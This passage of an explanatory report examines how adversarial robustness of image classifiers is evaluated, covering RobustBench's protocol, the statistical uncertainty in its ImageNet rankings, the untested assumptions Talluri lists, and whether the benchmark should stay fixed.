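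The result supports a claim such as "on ImageNet photographs, these weights for model A are more robust at 4/255 than these weights for model B, under this attack". It doesn't support claims about the two architectures in general, new heads or other datasets. The smallest useful study of new heads trains three per backbone on one random subset, and its conclusion holds only for that subset.

### RobustBench as an existing protocol

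RobustBench already standardises several of these steps. Its library offers the weights of many robust models in a common format, so researchers can test the same networks. For ImageNet, Croce and colleagues chose one random set of 5,000 validation images and published their identifiers, and every entry is tested on those images with AutoAttack at 4/255. The maintainers run the evaluation themselves instead of relying on reported figures. Submitters need a public paper and must share their model's weights with the maintainers, who may temporarily list a model without weights as "unverified".

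The benchmark accepts only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- their gradients with respect to the image are generally not zero;
- they give the same output every time for the same image;
- they don't run an optimisation loop while classifying.

Defences that break these conditions often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and no standard attack works reliably on all of them. The second condition excludes the oscillator network and most diffusion-based purification, so Habibi and colleagues cite RobustBench scores only as context for their own. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions could discourage research on the excluded kinds of defence.

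AutoAttack also prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy to more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient attacks reached. The k-winners-take-all model prompted this rule. Repeating Square Attack from 30 random starts lowered that model's accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%. The warning still misses some unreliable evaluations. RobustBench doesn't mark the leading MeanSparse model for CIFAR-10 as potentially unreliable, even though an adapted attack lowered its score by more than two points.

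These are the five highest entries on the ImageNet list of Croce and colleagues:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, pretrained with MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| Swin-L from ARES-Bench | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| The same Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| MixedNUTS, which combines a ConvNeXtV2-L and a Swin-L | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| ConvNeXt-L from ARES-Bench | 78.02% | 58.48% |

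RobustBench's list may lack newer models. As of August 2025, its code had last been changed on 31 March 2025, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

The leader is ahead by 6 images out of 5,000. That lead would be statistically clear only if the two models' results differed on fewer than ten images, which is very unlikely for separately trained networks. Even the version of the image-processing software matters at this scale. Croce and colleagues saw it change one model's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points, or 8 images. AutoAttack's randomness matters much less. Over four runs on a ResNet-18, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.01 points, so repeating the attack with new seeds captures almost none of the real uncertainty.

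RobustBench's ImageNet results, measured on 5,000 images, generalise well to other photographs of the same kind when the weights, classes and budget stay the same. Some evidence suggests that robustness results also generalise to slightly different images. When Croce and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 models on related test sets with the same ten classes, the models' robust accuracy on those sets correlated clearly with their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

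The list doesn't support general claims about architectures, because its entries are the models that researchers chose to submit. These models differ in training data, recipe and purpose, and some groups submitted several. Comparing the Swin-B that scored 38.3% with any ConvNeXt on the list would make transformers look far worse, even though the best Swin-B and the best ConvNeXt-B score about the same.

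Comparing two models from the same group is more informative. The large Swin from ARES-Bench leads its ConvNeXt counterpart by 1.1 points on RobustBench's images, about half the lead that Liu and colleagues measured on 1,000 images. The benchmark does not cover retrained heads or smaller sets of classes.

### Untested assumptions in robustness research

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, presents a set of testing tools together with an analysis of nine sources on robustness evaluation, eight of them papers or benchmarks from 2020 to 2025 and the ninth a toolkit from 2026. The analysis lists eight assumptions that this literature relies on but, according to Talluri, never explicitly validates:

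| Assumption | Talluri's risk rating |
|---|---|
| A fixed set of attacks represents safety | High |
| Average robustness is close to worst-case robustness | High |
| RDI, a fast score based on features, works beyond convolutional networks | Medium to high |
| Success in simplified hacking exercises predicts success against real systems | Medium |
| One random draw is enough to test a randomised defence | Medium |
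| Continual robust training keeps models safe after deployment | Medium |
| TRADES, a form of adversarial training, gives stable robustness with its default settings | Medium |
| The weights on leaderboards match the published code | Low to medium |

The item on hacking exercises is about language-model agents that try to break defences against adversarial examples. In the 2025 study Talluri cites, one agent succeeded on 75% of the simplified tasks but only 13% of those with real defence code, so good results on the exercises are weak evidence that an agent could carry out the adaptive attacks an evaluation needs. Several of the other assumptions are also known to be false in some cases. Kassis and colleagues showed how much testing a purification defence with a single random draw can overstate its robustness. For average robustness, Talluri cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine types of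 attack, in which robustness against the worst attack fell below random guessing.

In Talluri's own experiment, ten CIFAR-10 models lost an average of 12.3 points when their scores were averaged over several norms, and 23.5 points when only the worst norm counted. (The abstract gives the gap between average and worst case as 23.5 points, but these figures make it 11.2.) Most of these models had been trained against the maximum norm alone, so the result is mainly evidence against extending a claim about one norm to others.

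The list is useful for planning an evaluation, but the risk ratings are one independent researcher's judgement of a small selection of sources, and some of the data are unreliable. Talluri reports that RDI, which compares the distances between classes with the spread inside each class, ranks the ten models almost as AutoAttack does, with a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.82. However, three of the ten robust accuracies in that comparison differ from the figures that Croce and colleagues give for the models named. For example, Talluri gives 71.07% for one WideResNet, while Croce and colleagues give 63.35%. Counting pairs in Talluri's table gives a $\tau$ of 0.87. Replacing the three accuracies with Croce and colleagues' figures lowers it to 0.56, assuming that the RDI scores belong to the models named. That correlation would be too weak to justify using RDI in place of an attack, and may be too weak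 even for choosing which models to attack.

### Should the benchmark stay fixed?

Talluri argues that if a fixed set of attacks doesn't represent safety, every leaderboard ranking is valid only when it is made. RobustBench's history supports this, since MeanSparse models lost the lead on both the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lists because of adapted attacks. Such changes are likely to become more frequent as researchers increasingly tune their defences against AutoAttack.

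Attacks can also overfit to the models they are tested on. Before RobustBench, researchers usually tested new attacks on the same two robust models. Croce and colleagues note that the best attack on one of these models beat the runner-up by only 0.03 points, and they suggest that some attacks may have overfitted to the two models.

The usual argument for a fixed test is that results can't be compared without one. If one group reports 60% under its own attack and another reports 57% under a different one, the gap may come from either the models or the attacks. An earlier project, RobustML, collected claims about defences but had no baseline test and relied entirely on volunteers to attack them. According to Croce and colleagues, volunteers didn't do this often enough to give a comprehensive picture of the field.

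The objection is convincing for attacks but much weaker for images. Recht and colleagues found that new ImageNet photographs lowered every model's clean accuracy but hardly changed the models' ranking, even after years of research on the old photographs. This suggests that a fixed set of images can stay useful for a long time, although no study of comparable size has repeated the result for robust accuracy. Developers can still overfit to 5,000 published images by testing many variants and submitting the best. Testing the leading models on another random 5,000 images from the validation set would show whether this has happened.

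RobustBench handles the problem by listing each model's lowest known accuracy beside its AutoAttack accuracy. AutoAttack tests every model the same way, so its results suit comparisons, though they may overestimate the accuracy of unusual models by several points. The lowest known accuracy is the better estimate for a single model, but it is less fair for ranking because it depends on how hard other people have tried to break each model. For example, a popular model may have been tested with a dozen attacks adapted to it, while another listed model has been tested with none.

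Running every improved attack on all the old models would keep both advantages, and shared weights make this possible. Croce and colleagues say they would replace AutoAttack if another standard attack consistently beat it with a similar amount of computation. The benchmark would then need a version number, and papers would have to cite it, because the same model could score 59% under the old attack and 57% under the new one.
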